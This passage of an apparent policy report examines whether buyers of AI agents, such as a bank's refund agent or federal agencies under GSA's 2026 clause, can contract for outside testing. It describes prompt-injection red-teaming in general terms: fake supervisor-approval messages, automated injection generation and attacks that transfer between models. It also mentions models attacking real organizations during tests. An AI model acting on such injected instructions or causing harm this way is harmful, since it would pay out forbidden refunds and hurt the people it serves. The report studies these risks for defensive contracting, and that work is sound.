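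US federal guidance went further for about six months. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024) was a memo to federal agencies from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees their spending. It required contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety to give agencies enough access and time to test in real-world conditions, expressly including "testing carried out by others" on the agency's behalf. Contracts also could not stop an agency from disclosing how it tested or what it found. However, an agency could instead accept the vendor's own results if they were detailed enough for someone to verify.

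In April 2025 the new administration rescinded that memo and issued OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). The replacement's testing terms are broader in that they are no longer limited to AI that affects rights or safety. Vendors must still give agencies the access and time they need for an independent evaluation, and the vendor should not see the test data. But the replacement omits the language about testing by others, and contracts now only have to let agencies disclose results internally. An agency may still hire a testing firm under the new text, but it has less to cite if a vendor objects, and it may be unable to warn a buyer outside government about what the firm finds.

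*How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) advises US states to require every vendor to provide a fact sheet on matters such as training data, performance and known limits. It also recommends making renewal depend on testing ("no test, no renewal"), but doesn't specify who should do the testing.

| Guide | Applies to | Strongest right it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, high-risk version | High-risk AI bought by EU public bodies | Audit by an auditor the buyer chooses |
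| The same template, light version | Other AI bought by EU public bodies | Documents, including records of the supplier's tests |
| Young (rescinded) | US federal AI affecting rights or safety | Testing by outsiders for the agency, or the vendor's own results |
| OMB | US federal AI contracts | Testing by the agency, or by the vendor under close monitoring |
| National Law Review | Companies that buy AI | Red-teaming by the customer |
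| Council on Criminal Justice | Criminal-justice AI of substantial risk | Independent validation and expert audits, with no rule on who picks the validator |
| Kim and Kesari | AI bought by US states | Fact sheets, and testing before renewal |

Of these seven guides, only the rescinded federal memo expressly provides for testing by an outsider who works for the buyer, and only as one of two options. The Council on Criminal Justice comes closest among the other six. Seven is a small sample, and other guides may include stronger testing rights. But judging by these, outside testing rights are still an aspiration, even if a buyer hears them called "leading practice."

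Signed contracts probably contain less than the guides recommend. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. About 77% were boilerplate, and 5.3% dealt with transparency, a category that includes audit rights and reporting duties. These are shares of provisions, so they don't show how many contracts had an audit right, let alone a testing right.

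### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's experience shows the risk of having no independent check on a system's decisions. In August 2011, the state hired the software company FAST Enterprises to configure a system called MiDAS for its Unemployment Insurance Agency. MiDAS went live in October 2013. Among other things, it looked for dishonest benefit claims.

In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained how MiDAS worked. It was much simpler than the bank's agent and followed fixed decision rules that the agency supplied. When an employer's wage records didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within 10 or 14 days, it issued a finding of fraud. It could do the same to people who replied that they had not meant to give false information, because certain multiple-choice answers always led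 to a finding of fraud. It then demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the amount, and if the claimant didn't pay, it intercepted their tax refunds.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015 (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The state later reviewed 22,427 of its automated decisions and overturned 20,965 of them, or 93% (Associated Press, 2017). In a second review, of more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed, the state reversed about 70% (Associated Press, *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases*, 2017). The 93% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to every fraud finding of the period. The state said it was refunding $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated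 System Finally Settled*, 2024).

Kim and Kesari report that the MiDAS contract had no meaningful provision for independent performance auditing, and that the $78 million contract for its replacement has none either. Michigan did pay a consulting company, CSG Government Solutions, for "independent oversight" of the project. According to an agency manager, this mostly meant keeping MiDAS on schedule and on budget, and making sure it had the functions the agency had requested. Those functions included automatic fraud findings. CSG was also an awkward choice for a neutral reviewer, because it had advised the agency on fraud policy. It had recommended that an examiner review the system's decisions, but also that the agency overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud.

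An outside tester with a few invented claimants would probably have found the main faults in MiDAS before launch. If one claimant had admitted a mistake but denied any intent to deceive, and another had moved house and never received the questionnaire, MiDAS would have flagged both as fraudsters.

It is less clear that a testing right would have protected the real claimants. The agency controlled the decision rules, and nothing in the court's account suggests that FAST refused to let anyone test them. In a later opinion in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan cited testimony from Stephen Geskey, an agency lawyer who had recommended against the fraud rules and whose advice went "unheeded". The managers who ignored him could have ignored a tester too. State auditors examined MiDAS, but their report came more than two years after launch. In its reply, quoted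 in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the agency stressed that nobody had breached the system's servers.

Michigan therefore needed a duty to test as well as a right, and someone outside the agency with the power to delay the launch. The bank's clause allows it to test the agent but can't require it to. The bank's board could require testing by ordering that the refund tool stay off until the agent has passed.

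### The blank annexes

The contract needs to define what counts as passing a test, which model clauses rarely do. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the European template's article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "an empty shell". The article requires an "appropriate level" of each and leaves the details to two annexes. The annex on accuracy contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. The annex on robustness and security lists some kinds of attack, such as corrupted training data, but the buyer must fill in the measures against them.

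Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, expects this to favor vendors. A buyer without technical staff will fill the blanks with whatever the vendor proposes, and the few buyers who could write good annexes probably didn't need the template. He also worries that buyers will think the template has dealt with the problem. The same objection applies to the bank's clause. If Schedule 3 is empty and the tester obtains forbidden refunds in 2% of attacks, the integrator can reply that 2% is appropriate.

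No general template could fill these blanks, because an error rate that is tolerable for small refunds would be reckless for drug doses. A right to test is useful even without a pass mark, because the bank can see the 2% result and decide to leave the refund tool off. The first test also gives the bank a starting figure for negotiating a limit.

For a narrow task such as refunds, the bank can write the schedule itself. The limits here are again invented:

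| Failure | Limit | How the tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| Payment above $50 without staff approval | None | Requests sent straight to the payment connector, as well as attacks through the chat |
| Forbidden refund after an attack | Below 1%, with 95% confidence | The dummy payment system's ledger |
| Honest claim turned down | No more often than the bank's staff do it | 1,000 past complaints, graded by people who don't know whether the agent or a colleague answered |

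The words "with 95% confidence" mean that the tester needs about 300 independent attempts with no successes, or 473 with at most one, to pass the agent. If the contract left them out, a tester could pass the agent after 20 attempts with no successes. The requirement in the third row prevents the integrator from meeting the one in the second row by having the agent turn everybody down.

The schedule limits harms and leaves the choice of attacks to the tester, because a fixed list of attacks would soon be out of date. Some qualities are harder to specify. The National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) recommends measurable commitments where possible, but accepts that customers often can't verify a model's accuracy or bias and may have to rely on the vendor's warranties. A tester can check more of a model's accuracy and bias than the article implies, at least for one defined task,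 though probably not for an assistant that employees use for all kinds of work.

The objection is strongest for small buyers. A town that buys software to assess benefit claims may have nobody who can write such a schedule. Sanchez-Graells suggests investing in a library of well-developed options for each annex, and Kim and Kesari think a group of states could adapt existing standards into model clauses within a year. US states could spread these clauses through an existing purchasing program, in which one state negotiates terms that others adopt. Over four in five of the more than 600 state AI contracts in one dataset came through this program. At present it can also spread a contract with no testing right to dozens of governments at once.

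## Why do frontier providers rarely grant the right?

Most contracts between frontier providers and their customers are private, so outsiders can't count how many include a testing right. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms don't include one. Both companies' policies allow exceptions but don't show how often the companies grant them.

The best evidence about negotiated contracts comes from companies that buy AI models and build on them. In 2026, trade associations commented on a contract clause that the General Services Administration (GSA) had proposed for AI sold to US agencies. The clause would let the government test models with benchmarks it kept secret. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) describes the major providers' terms as "standardized, non-negotiable", even in agreements for large businesses.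 It adds that these providers don't accept duties that a customer tries to pass on to them, or certify their compliance for individual customers' contracts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Industry Response to Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026) lists broad audit rights based on undisclosed benchmarks among the requirements that "go well beyond commercial norms".

These groups have a motive to exaggerate, since a contractor that wants to avoid a duty will say that its supplier would never agree to it. The coalition neither counts contracts nor names a provider that refused. "Non-negotiable" is also too strong for the whole market, since OpenAI accepted special limits on suspension for US government buyers. A large bank may well have negotiated a testing right that OpenAI's publicity clause prevents it from announcing. The standard terms and these accounts suggest that the right is rare,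 but no one can put a percentage on it.

### Who objects, and to what

Frontier providers belong to some of these associations. TechNet's *Member Announcements* report that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI developer Cohere joined the technology lobby group, but don't show whether they are still members. Executives from Google and Amazon sat on TechNet's executive council in 2025. The Business Software Alliance (2026) lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere as members, but not Anthropic or Google. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement doesn't name its members in its filing.

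An association's position may not reflect the view of every member. The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to apply the clause only to companies that develop models. That would have put the burden on OpenAI and spared many of the alliance's other members, so OpenAI may not have agreed with the request.

The associations were also objecting to a long clause that covered data ownership, political neutrality and many other matters besides testing, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to the bank. The table separates a black-box test, in which the tester sends messages to the bank's own service and sees only the responses, from deeper access to logs, documents or the model's internals. "Stated" means that a trade association gave the reason, and "inferred" means that it follows from providers' rules or incentives.

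| Reason for refusing | Basis | Counts against a black-box test? | Counts against deeper access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers look like attackers | Inferred | Yes | Slightly |
| Attack methods may leak | Inferred | Yes | Yes |
| Customers share infrastructure | Stated | Slightly | Yes |
| Models and instructions are trade secrets | Stated | No | Yes |
| Individual arrangements don't scale | Stated | Slightly | Yes |
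| Findings create liability | Stated | Yes | Yes |
| Findings bring bad publicity | Inferred | Yes | Yes |
| Integrators can't bind the provider | Stated | Yes | Yes |
| Buyers lack bargaining power | Stated | Yes | Yes |

### Telling testers from attackers

A message claiming that a supervisor has approved a refund looks the same whether a fraudster or a tester wrote it. If a provider promised not to suspend testers, it would need a way to recognize them. A criminal could then pose as a tester or steal a tester's login.

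The promise could be narrow, however. The bank wants the model's safeguards left on, because it is paying to find out whether they work, so it only needs the provider to keep the account open. A dishonest tester could still use the promise to keep trying until an attack worked. But extra attempts to get refunds from a dummy payment system can't do the provider much harm, whereas extra attempts to get weapons instructions could. The provider could agree to let one declared account attempt refund attacks on stated dates, and keep its right to suspend the account for anything else. Anthropic already adjusts some of its cybersecurity blocks for testers it has verified, so providers can make such distinctions, though they would still have to check each applicant.

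Leaks of attack methods are a more serious worry. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks can carry over from one scenario or model to another, so a method that works on the bank's agent may also work on other customers' agents. A testing firm with fifty bank clients would build up a collection of such methods that would be valuable to criminals. Deeper access would make the collection more dangerous, since anyone who knows a filter's rules can write messages that avoid them.

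The best reply is that criminals look for these methods anyway, and a provider that hears about one from a tester has a chance to respond before a criminal uses it. The bank's illustrative clause lets it share findings with the provider at once but forbids publishing the details of attacks that nobody has fixed. But some prompt injections have no reliable fix, so the clause could keep their details secret for years. The provider also can't know how well an unfamiliar testing firm protects its files, though it could fairly insist on minimum security standards, which is a smaller demand than a veto over the bank's choice.

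### Shared infrastructure and constant updates

TechNet's *Comments on Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001, Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that commercial AI services rely on the same infrastructure, updates and security controls for many customers. In its view, GSA's terms would force vendors to maintain a separate product for the government. The Business Software Alliance adds that logs can mix several customers' records.

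This is a weak objection to a black-box test, because the bank's tester would send messages through the same servers as everyone else and stay within the account's usage limits. The objection is a good reason to refuse a tester who wants to attack the servers themselves or read the provider's raw logs, which could contain other customers' data.

But a compromise on logs is possible. The Business Software Alliance accepts that the government needs audit records good enough to investigate and troubleshoot its own use of a system, and suggests keeping them separate from other records. It objects to disclosing a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), its internal mechanics, or the logic that routes requests between models. The bank's tester mainly needs records of which document the agent read and what payment it tried to make. Disclosing those would probably be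 acceptable, and the integrator already holds most of them.

The associations have a stronger case against the notice period. GSA wanted 30 days' notice of material changes, and the bank's clause applies the same period to any change to the model, instructions, filters or tools. The Business Software Alliance points out that a mandatory wait could leave a known security hole open for a month. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized developers, says that each component of a modern service can change several times a day and that collecting and reporting every change is infeasible. The bank's clause has both problems because it has no exception for emergencies or trivial changes.

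The Business Software Alliance would require notice only for changes that adversely affect security, data handling or functions the customer relies on. Vendors could report emergency patches afterward. The bank could easily accept the emergency exception. Limiting notice to adverse changes is riskier because the vendor would decide which changes were harmful, and often nobody can tell without a test. In Litvak's email experiment, the same instruction had a small effect on one model and a very large effect on another. A reasonable compromise would require advance notice of a new model version or new standing instructions, and prompt notice of urgent patches after they are made.

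Keeping an old model running while the bank retests is harder to arrange. The provider has to reserve computing capacity for that model, and a single bank's testing schedule is a poor reason to do so. The provider could instead publish one retirement date for all customers, far enough ahead for each to retest.

### Trade secrets and secret tests

Vendors worry that a tester might learn proprietary information. TechNet calls the standing instructions that providers write "highly sensitive proprietary assets" and warns that explaining how a system makes decisions could reveal its design. It also objects to disclosing vendors' own test methods, at least without clearer limits and confidentiality protections.

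None of this counts against a black-box test, because the tester receives only what the bank's customers could receive. If an attack gets the agent to reveal its standing instructions, any customer could have obtained them the same way, and the integrator should want to know. A tester who asks to read those instructions in advance is asking for a secret, but it is usually the integrator's, and a confidentiality agreement can protect it. The objection is strongest against access to the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues' experiments suggest that this access would add little to a measurement of how often the agent makes wrong payments, so the bank can usually do without it.

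Secrecy can also make failures harder to notice. FedScoop's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* describes a July 2026 letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. More than 230 companies signed it, including Google and OpenAI, which both sell closed models. The signatories warned that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They were not asking for customer testing rights, but their warning is a good argument for granting those rights.

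The vendors' other complaint was that GSA's drafts let the government judge a model with its own benchmarks, which it generally didn't have to disclose. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, an earlier filing by the same coalition, calls this a "black box" evaluation, in which a contractor could fail on criteria it never had a chance to address. TechNet makes a similar complaint and adds that concepts such as neutrality and bias depend on who is judging and how they build the test. The Business Software Alliance prefers widely accepted benchmarks with public documentation.

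The complaint is fair when the standard is vague and failure is expensive. A vendor that loses a contract because an agency found its model insufficiently "neutral" can't easily dispute the result or prepare for the next test. Published benchmarks have weaknesses too, because a vendor can tune its model to pass them and they are of little use for checking whether the model gets the bank's refund policy right.

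The Association for Competitive Technology offers a sensible compromise. It recognizes the worry that companies will build models just to pass a known test, so it asks at minimum for a general description of what the government will measure, fixed when the parties sign the contract. It also wants a reasonable period to correct failures. The bank's clause comes close to this, since its schedule sets numerical limits in advance and only the attacks are secret. Limits that clear answer most of the objection, though a bank that wanted to test its agent for "fairness" would first have to define that term.

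### What would it cost?

Trade associations say that individual arrangements don't scale. TechNet makes this argument against many of GSA's terms, and the Business Software Alliance makes it against written notices for each contracting officer. On testing, the alliance complains that GSA put no limits on the scope, frequency or method of its assessments.

An invented example gives a sense of the scale. Suppose 1,000 customers each commission one test a year, and each test takes three days of the provider's staff time. If one employee works 220 days a year, the provider needs:

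1,000 × 3 ÷ 220 ≈ 14 full-time staff

If each employee costs $400,000 a year, another invented figure, three days of one employee's time cost about $5,500. The provider could charge the customer for that. A bank already paying an outside firm for weeks of work probably wouldn't abandon the test over $5,500, although a small town might.

The estimate leaves out a lot. Few engineers can answer a tester's questions, and supporting tests takes them away from other work. Lawyers have to agree on the scope of each test, and someone has to investigate the findings, including the mistaken ones. Requests would probably bunch up after a new model comes out, so an average of 14 people could mean 40 in one month and five in the next. The estimate also excludes computing costs. It ignores some savings too, because if fifty customers report the same weakness, the provider only has to investigate it once.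 The largest uncertainty is the number of customers. With 10,000 tests a year, the provider would need about 136 people.

Three days is also far too high an estimate for a simple black-box test, where the provider may only have to approve a declared account and record the dates. At half an hour per request, 1,000 requests would take 500 hours, less than a third of one person's working year. Cost is therefore a poor reason to refuse permission for attacks on the bank's own agent, though it is a much better reason not to provide every customer with an engineer.

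The integrator does more of the work. Under the bank's clause, the integrator provides up to 40 free hours a year. For an integrator with a dozen banks, that is up to 480 hours, or a bit over a quarter of one employee's time. A company of ten people would notice the cost. One answer is a pooled test, in which several customers of the same vendor share the results of a single test. TechNet praises a similar arrangement in FedRAMP, a program that lets US agencies rely on a common security assessment of a cloud service. A pooled test of the refund agent would cover the integrator's product but miss each bank's own policy documents and payment limits.

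### Liability and headlines

A report that describes a fault can become evidence against the vendor. Under GSA's drafts, a contractor whose model failed the neutrality rules could lose the contract and have to pay for shutting the system down. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*, a legal commentary on the first draft, adds that contractors could face claims under the False Claims Act, a US law that allows triple damages when a company bills the government dishonestly. The bank can't use that law against its integrator, but if customers lose money through a fault that a tester had already reported, the integrator can't claim it didn't know about the fault.

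The Business Software Alliance proposed that a contractor would meet its duty to check its suppliers if it reasonably relied on their documents and had no "actual knowledge" of a violation. This is fair for faults the contractor could not have found. But a test report that revealed a violation would give the contractor that knowledge, so it could be legally safer if it never let anyone test.

The best remedy is to allow time for repairs. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement suggests that liability begin only after a fixed period, such as 30 or 60 days from written notice. The bank's clause already gives the integrator time to repair a fault before the bank can stop paying. The contract could also state that a fault repaired on time is not a breach. That would protect the integrator from legal action by the bank, but not by a regulator or an injured customer.

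Vendors also fear that buyers will use tests as a pretext. The Coalition for Government Procurement worried that an agency could use a dispute about neutrality to leave a contract early and make the contractor pay for the move. The Association for Competitive Technology thought that test methods might change because an official disliked how a company had negotiated. A bank that regretted its purchase could order an unusually harsh test. Agreeing on numerical limits in advance makes this harder but can't rule it out, because the tester still chooses the attacks.

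Fear of bad publicity is a plausible reason, though an inferred one. A headline reporting that a bank's agent paid 4% of fraudulent claims would probably name the famous model inside it, and few readers would learn that the integrator had written careless instructions. Providers do publish embarrassing findings about their own models, as Anthropic did after its models attacked real organizations, but they choose the timing and write the explanation themselves. A provider could reasonably ask to see a report before publication and add a reply. If it still objected, the bank could agree not to publish and still run the test, since it doesn't need anyone else to read the report to decide about the refund tool. Other buyers would lose more, because they would have to find the same faults themselves.

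### Passing duties up the chain

The most forceful argument in the filings is that an integrator can't commit the company that supplies its model. The Business Software Alliance says that flow-down clauses would in practice be "flow ups", because the supplier at the end of the chain is a frontier provider far more powerful than the contractor. A contractor that hires a subcontractor for one government project can make the government's terms a condition of the job. But it usually gets its AI model under a general agreement that covers all its business, and the provider may not know about the project. The alliance concludes that companies building on models can't pass such duties to the developers "in almost any instance".

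The coalition reports the same difficulty with updates, because a contractor often won't know a model has changed unless the provider publishes release notes. The coalition asks GSA to excuse contractors when a provider refuses to change its terms or hand over information. FedScoop reports that Palantir, a software company that sells systems built on other companies' models, told GSA it was "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to assume it could meet the rule's standards for models it doesn't control.

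This explains why an integrator may be afraid to promise the bank a test, but not why a provider would refuse to allow one, since the provider's consent would remove the problem. The filings are also little evidence of how a provider would respond to such a modest request. GSA's drafts included restrictions on data, neutrality and disclosure, whereas the bank mainly needs the provider to allow attacks within a written scope. A company could reject all of GSA's terms and still agree to the bank's request.

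Integrators can also support some testing themselves. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement accepts that a contractor can document its own prompts, check its document-retrieval system and sample its outputs. Integrators could open all of these to the bank's tester, although tests that attack the running model may still need the provider's permission.

Buyers can also avoid needing a provider's permission by using an open-weight model. The Business Software Alliance says that publishers of these models will never sign a government's special terms. But an integrator that runs such a model on its own servers has no provider account to lose, so a tester can attack the model without the publisher's promise, provided the license doesn't forbid it. A bank that cares strongly about testing could ask its integrator for an open-weight model, though it might have to accept a less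 capable agent and would lose the safeguards that a provider runs around its own models.

### Bargaining power

Many buyers are too small to negotiate. Mondaq describes a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the US Department of Veterans Affairs and gets its AI through a "non-negotiable click-through API agreement". The bank may be much larger than its integrator, but the integrator has to persuade the provider and might account for a tiny share of the provider's sales.

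Even the US government can't assume that providers will accept its terms. At a GSA hearing in July 2026, Palantir's lawyer Menaka Kalaskar warned that if the major developers refused, agencies would have to buy the most advanced AI through other channels. FedScoop's *Despite revisions, GSA’s proposed AI acquisition rule still falls short, stakeholders say* quotes her as asking why GSA would take the risk. Palantir had an obvious interest in making the risk sound serious, and she was talking about what other companies might do. But providers do sometimes refuse. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's demand to allow any lawful use of its models, and the government responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk. That dispute was about limits on use, so it doesn't show that a provider would resist testing as firmly.

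Large buyers can still win some testing rights. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that GSA kept its right to run automated assessments in the final clause. Smaller buyers could negotiate as a group. The coalition suggested that GSA negotiate directly with the frontier companies and publish a list of those that accept its terms, so that each contractor wouldn't have to negotiate separately. A group of banks could do the same for testing, and providers might prefer one agreed set of rules to many slightly different requests. But somebody has to organize the group, and a bank that waits can benefit from the others' work without contributing.

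Buyers' lack of bargaining power may explain why the right is rare better than any of the technical objections do, though it is no argument against the right itself. A provider has little reason to spend lawyers' time on a request it can ignore without losing the sale. The contracts could settle this, but they are private. If large customers often get permission and small ones don't, the technical objections can't be decisive.

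### The testers that providers already admit

Frontier providers regularly let outsiders attack their models. OpenAI recruits external red-teamers, and Irregular has run security tests on models from several developers. These arrangements weaken any claim that outside attacks are too dangerous to allow or too hard to distinguish from crime. Providers handle secrecy and access for these testers, some of whom see unreleased models. The bank's tester, by contrast, wants to attack a released model through a service that thousands of customers already use.

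Providers have a fair reason to withhold the right. They can vet a handful of testers, agree on the scope with each, and stop working with one that is careless, but they would know much less about hundreds of firms hired by customers. The attacks on real organizations during Irregular's tests show that even a specialist firm can make a mistake that harms outsiders. A provider could therefore reasonably require testers to prove that they can isolate a test environment and protect their findings.

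But a provider that chooses the testers also controls what they examine, and OpenAI has no particular reason to ask an outside expert whether one bank's agent pays refunds it isn't allowed to pay. A provider that accepts outside testing only if it chooses the testers is protecting its control over what gets tested as well as its secrets.

An approved list of testing firms could meet part of the providers' concern, but a provider that kept the list could remove firms that found too many problems. An independent accreditor, of the kind Singapore has announced, could exclude firms for poor security or sloppy work and let the bank choose among the rest.

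## Which buyers have obtained testing rights?

US federal agencies and large European financial companies have come closest. Agencies can run automated tests on AI systems they buy through GSA, the federal purchasing agency, and some European banks and insurers can have people stage attacks on their technology suppliers' systems. Neither right quite fits the bank's refund agent. The American right seems to cover only automated tests, and European lawmakers adopted theirs in 2022 with cyberattacks and outages in mind.

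### GSA's three texts

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft, had the earliest and strongest wording. Under it, the government could test an AI product for bias, truthfulness, safety or anything else it chose, whenever it liked and with benchmarks of its own. These automated assessments would examine the product "as deployed and configured for government users", so they would cover more than the bare model. Contractors had to supply tools and interfaces for running those benchmarks on the production system that government staff use.

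The March draft also made the testing right hard to evade. It treated the benchmarks as government data, which contractors couldn't use for training, so a vendor that saw the questions was not allowed to tune its model to them. An agency and a vendor could renegotiate several parts of the clause for a particular order, but not the part on testing.

After heavy criticism from vendors, GSA published a second draft in June. The law firm Jenner & Block's comparison of the drafts, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), reports that the government kept its right to run unannounced assessments with its own benchmarks. The government would have to reveal those benchmarks only if it cited biased AI as the reason for acting against the contractor. GSA dropped both its demand for a license covering "any lawful Government purpose" and its rule against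 the system refusing requests because of the provider's own policies.

GSA issued the final clause on September 28, 2026, and it took effect on October 19. It is a deviation from GSA's regulations, which FedScoop describes as policy until GSA rescinds it or writes it into a formal rule. The government still "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments of the LLM" (large language model) for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choosing. The terms around that right changed a good deal:

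| | March draft | June draft | Clause in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data, with some exceptions | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Standard for the system | "Commercial efforts" to make it truthful and neutral | Contractor must ensure both | Reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity |
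| Government may suspend use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for shutdown costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Cap chosen by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |
| Suppliers covered | Every company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Four kinds of supplier, each with its own clause | Subcontractors that handle government data |

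An agency that gets a bad result can therefore switch the system off without first proving that the vendor broke the contract. It doesn't need a pass mark to do this, which avoids some of the trouble with blank annexes. Making the vendor pay is harder, because a vendor whose model scores badly may still have made reasonable efforts. Even if the agency terminates a $2 million order for cause, the vendor's share of the shutdown costs can't exceed $500,000.

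A testing right is also more useful if the buyer has time to retest after a change. In March, GSA wanted contractors to make reasonable efforts to offer a new model alongside the old one, for 30 days if the new version was major and 15 if it was minor. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) reports that the clause in force requires 30 days' written notice before a material change such as replacing the model. If the provider retires a model, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of the provider's notice and use best efforts to provide access to the successor. The agency could then rerun its benchmarks, but if the provider gives only two weeks' warning, the contractor can't give the agency 30 days' notice.

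### What an agency can test under the final clause

A federal agency that bought the bank's refund agent to return small permit fees would want to test it with the agency's own fee policy and payment limits.

The testing right probably covers the whole deployed system. The reported wording refers only to "the LLM", without the March phrase about deployment and configuration, so a vendor could argue that it covers only the bare model. But the June draft defined "LLM" to include system prompts, knowledge bases, retrieval, user interfaces and guardrails. The Business Software Alliance quoted that definition and asked GSA to limit it to the model. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, doesn't list this among the definitions that GSA changed, though the list also omits a narrower definition of data inputs that Mondaq (2026) describes.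 Contractors must also "configure" the LLM to be accurate, which would be an odd requirement if the clause didn't cover configuration.

The agency has a weaker claim to interfaces built for testing, though the final clause does require interfaces for other purposes. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, a system that retrieves documents or acts in several steps must provide a summary of its recorded steps through a documented API. The summary need not explain the model's internal reasoning, but it would help a tester see which policy document the agent read before it paid. However, an API that delivers logs won't necessarily accept 10,000 test messages. The agency could point to another duty Wiley's lawyers describe, which requires contractors to provide "technical capability" when compliance depends on how the LLM is configured and deployed, but writing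 the testing interface into the order would be safer.

It is also unclear whether an outside firm may run the tests, because the right belongs to "the Government". The March draft separately allowed authorized government contractors to use the AI system, which would have included a testing firm. The June draft then limited the government's license to the purposes and scope of work in each contract. Agencies routinely act through contractors, so a firm could probably run the assessments in the agency's name, but a vendor might object to a firm that also worked for its competitors. The federal memo that the White House rescinded in 2025 was clearer on this point because it expressly mentioned testing by others.

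The word "automated" most naturally excludes a person trying to trick the agent by hand, but it doesn't seem to exclude software that does the same thing. The agency could have one model write thousands of prompt injections, send them to the agent, and check a dummy ledger for forbidden payments. The clause lists safety among its subjects, so this looks like an automated assessment even though it is also red-teaming. Attack software can adapt to refusals as a person does, and it is improving, so the limit to automated testing may come to matter less. For now, the agency would miss any attacks that a skilled human would think of and the software wouldn't.

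Whether an attack is human or automated also affects whether the provider's terms apply. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a customer accepts by clicking. OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers bans bypassing safeguards, but the clause should override that ban when an agency runs an automated safety assessment under it. The ban would still apply to a human red-teamer whose work falls outside the testing right, because the clause would not conflict with it.

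These duties bind the company that signed the contract, which may be an integrator. Mondaq reports that the contractor must pass the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the AI, to the extent they handle government data. A frontier provider handles such data if it answers the agency's prompts on its own servers. But if the integrator rents Claude through Amazon or Google, the conversations stay with the cloud host, so the duties might not apply to Anthropic. The agency would still do well to get Anthropic's permission for prompt injection tests.

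### Has anyone used it?

There seems to be no public account of an agency using the right. By early December 2026, the clause had been in force for less than seven weeks, and GSA had not planned to start adding it to its largest existing family of contracts until November. An agency that tested a system under the clause also might not publish the result.

The government has some capacity to test. FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025) describes a GSA platform on which agencies can compare models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others before they buy. Each agency gets its own copy and keeps its own usage data. GSA launched the platform in August 2025, more than a year before the clause, so agencies testing models there were not exercising the contract right. Comparing models on the platform helps an agency choose one, but does not show how a contractor's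 finished product will handle the agency's permit fees.

Civil-liberties groups worry that the government could misuse the clause, which lets it look for "unsolicited ideological content". Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who supports tests for bias but fears that officials could call content they dislike "ideological" and refuse to work with the vendor. A private buyer such as a bank could also misuse a testing right, but only within its own contract, while the government can affect what a provider builds for all its customers.

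Agencies have long had the right to test ordinary technology. *Security Controls Compliance Testing* (2023), a clause used by the Department of Veterans Affairs, lets the department evaluate a contractor's security and privacy controls. Given ten working days' notice, the contractor must cooperate fully at every site that stores or processes the department's information. The clause describes the assessment as "government-sponsored," which leaves room for an outside assessor. The assessor could test whether an unauthorized person can access veterans' records, but the clause gives no clear right to test whether an AI agent gives veterans wrong answers.

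### Attacks on live systems in European finance

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial companies in the EU. It regulates their contracts for outside technology services and defines those services broadly enough to include an AI model rented over the internet.

How much a company can demand depends on what the service supports. Under DORA, a function is "critical or important" if its disruption would materially harm the company's finances, services or legal compliance. If a supplier supports such a function, the contract must give the company unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The company can appoint an outsider to exercise these rights, and the supplier must cooperate fully. The supplier must also take part in the company's threat-led penetration tests, which copy the methods of criminals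 or hostile states that might plausibly attack the company.

A refund agent with a $50 limit probably doesn't support a critical function, so if the bank in the example were in Paris, its contract would probably need only DORA's basic terms, such as help during incidents and certain rights to end the contract. An agent that handled all the bank's disputed payments could well support a critical function.

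Supervisors decide which companies must run threat-led tests, generally the larger ones, and those companies must do so at least every three years. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. A small control team at the company, which keeps the exercise secret from colleagues, agrees on the scope with the authority.
2. An outside intelligence firm works out who might attack the company and how.
3. Red-teamers attack the live systems for at least 12 weeks, while the company's defenders respond as they would to real criminals.
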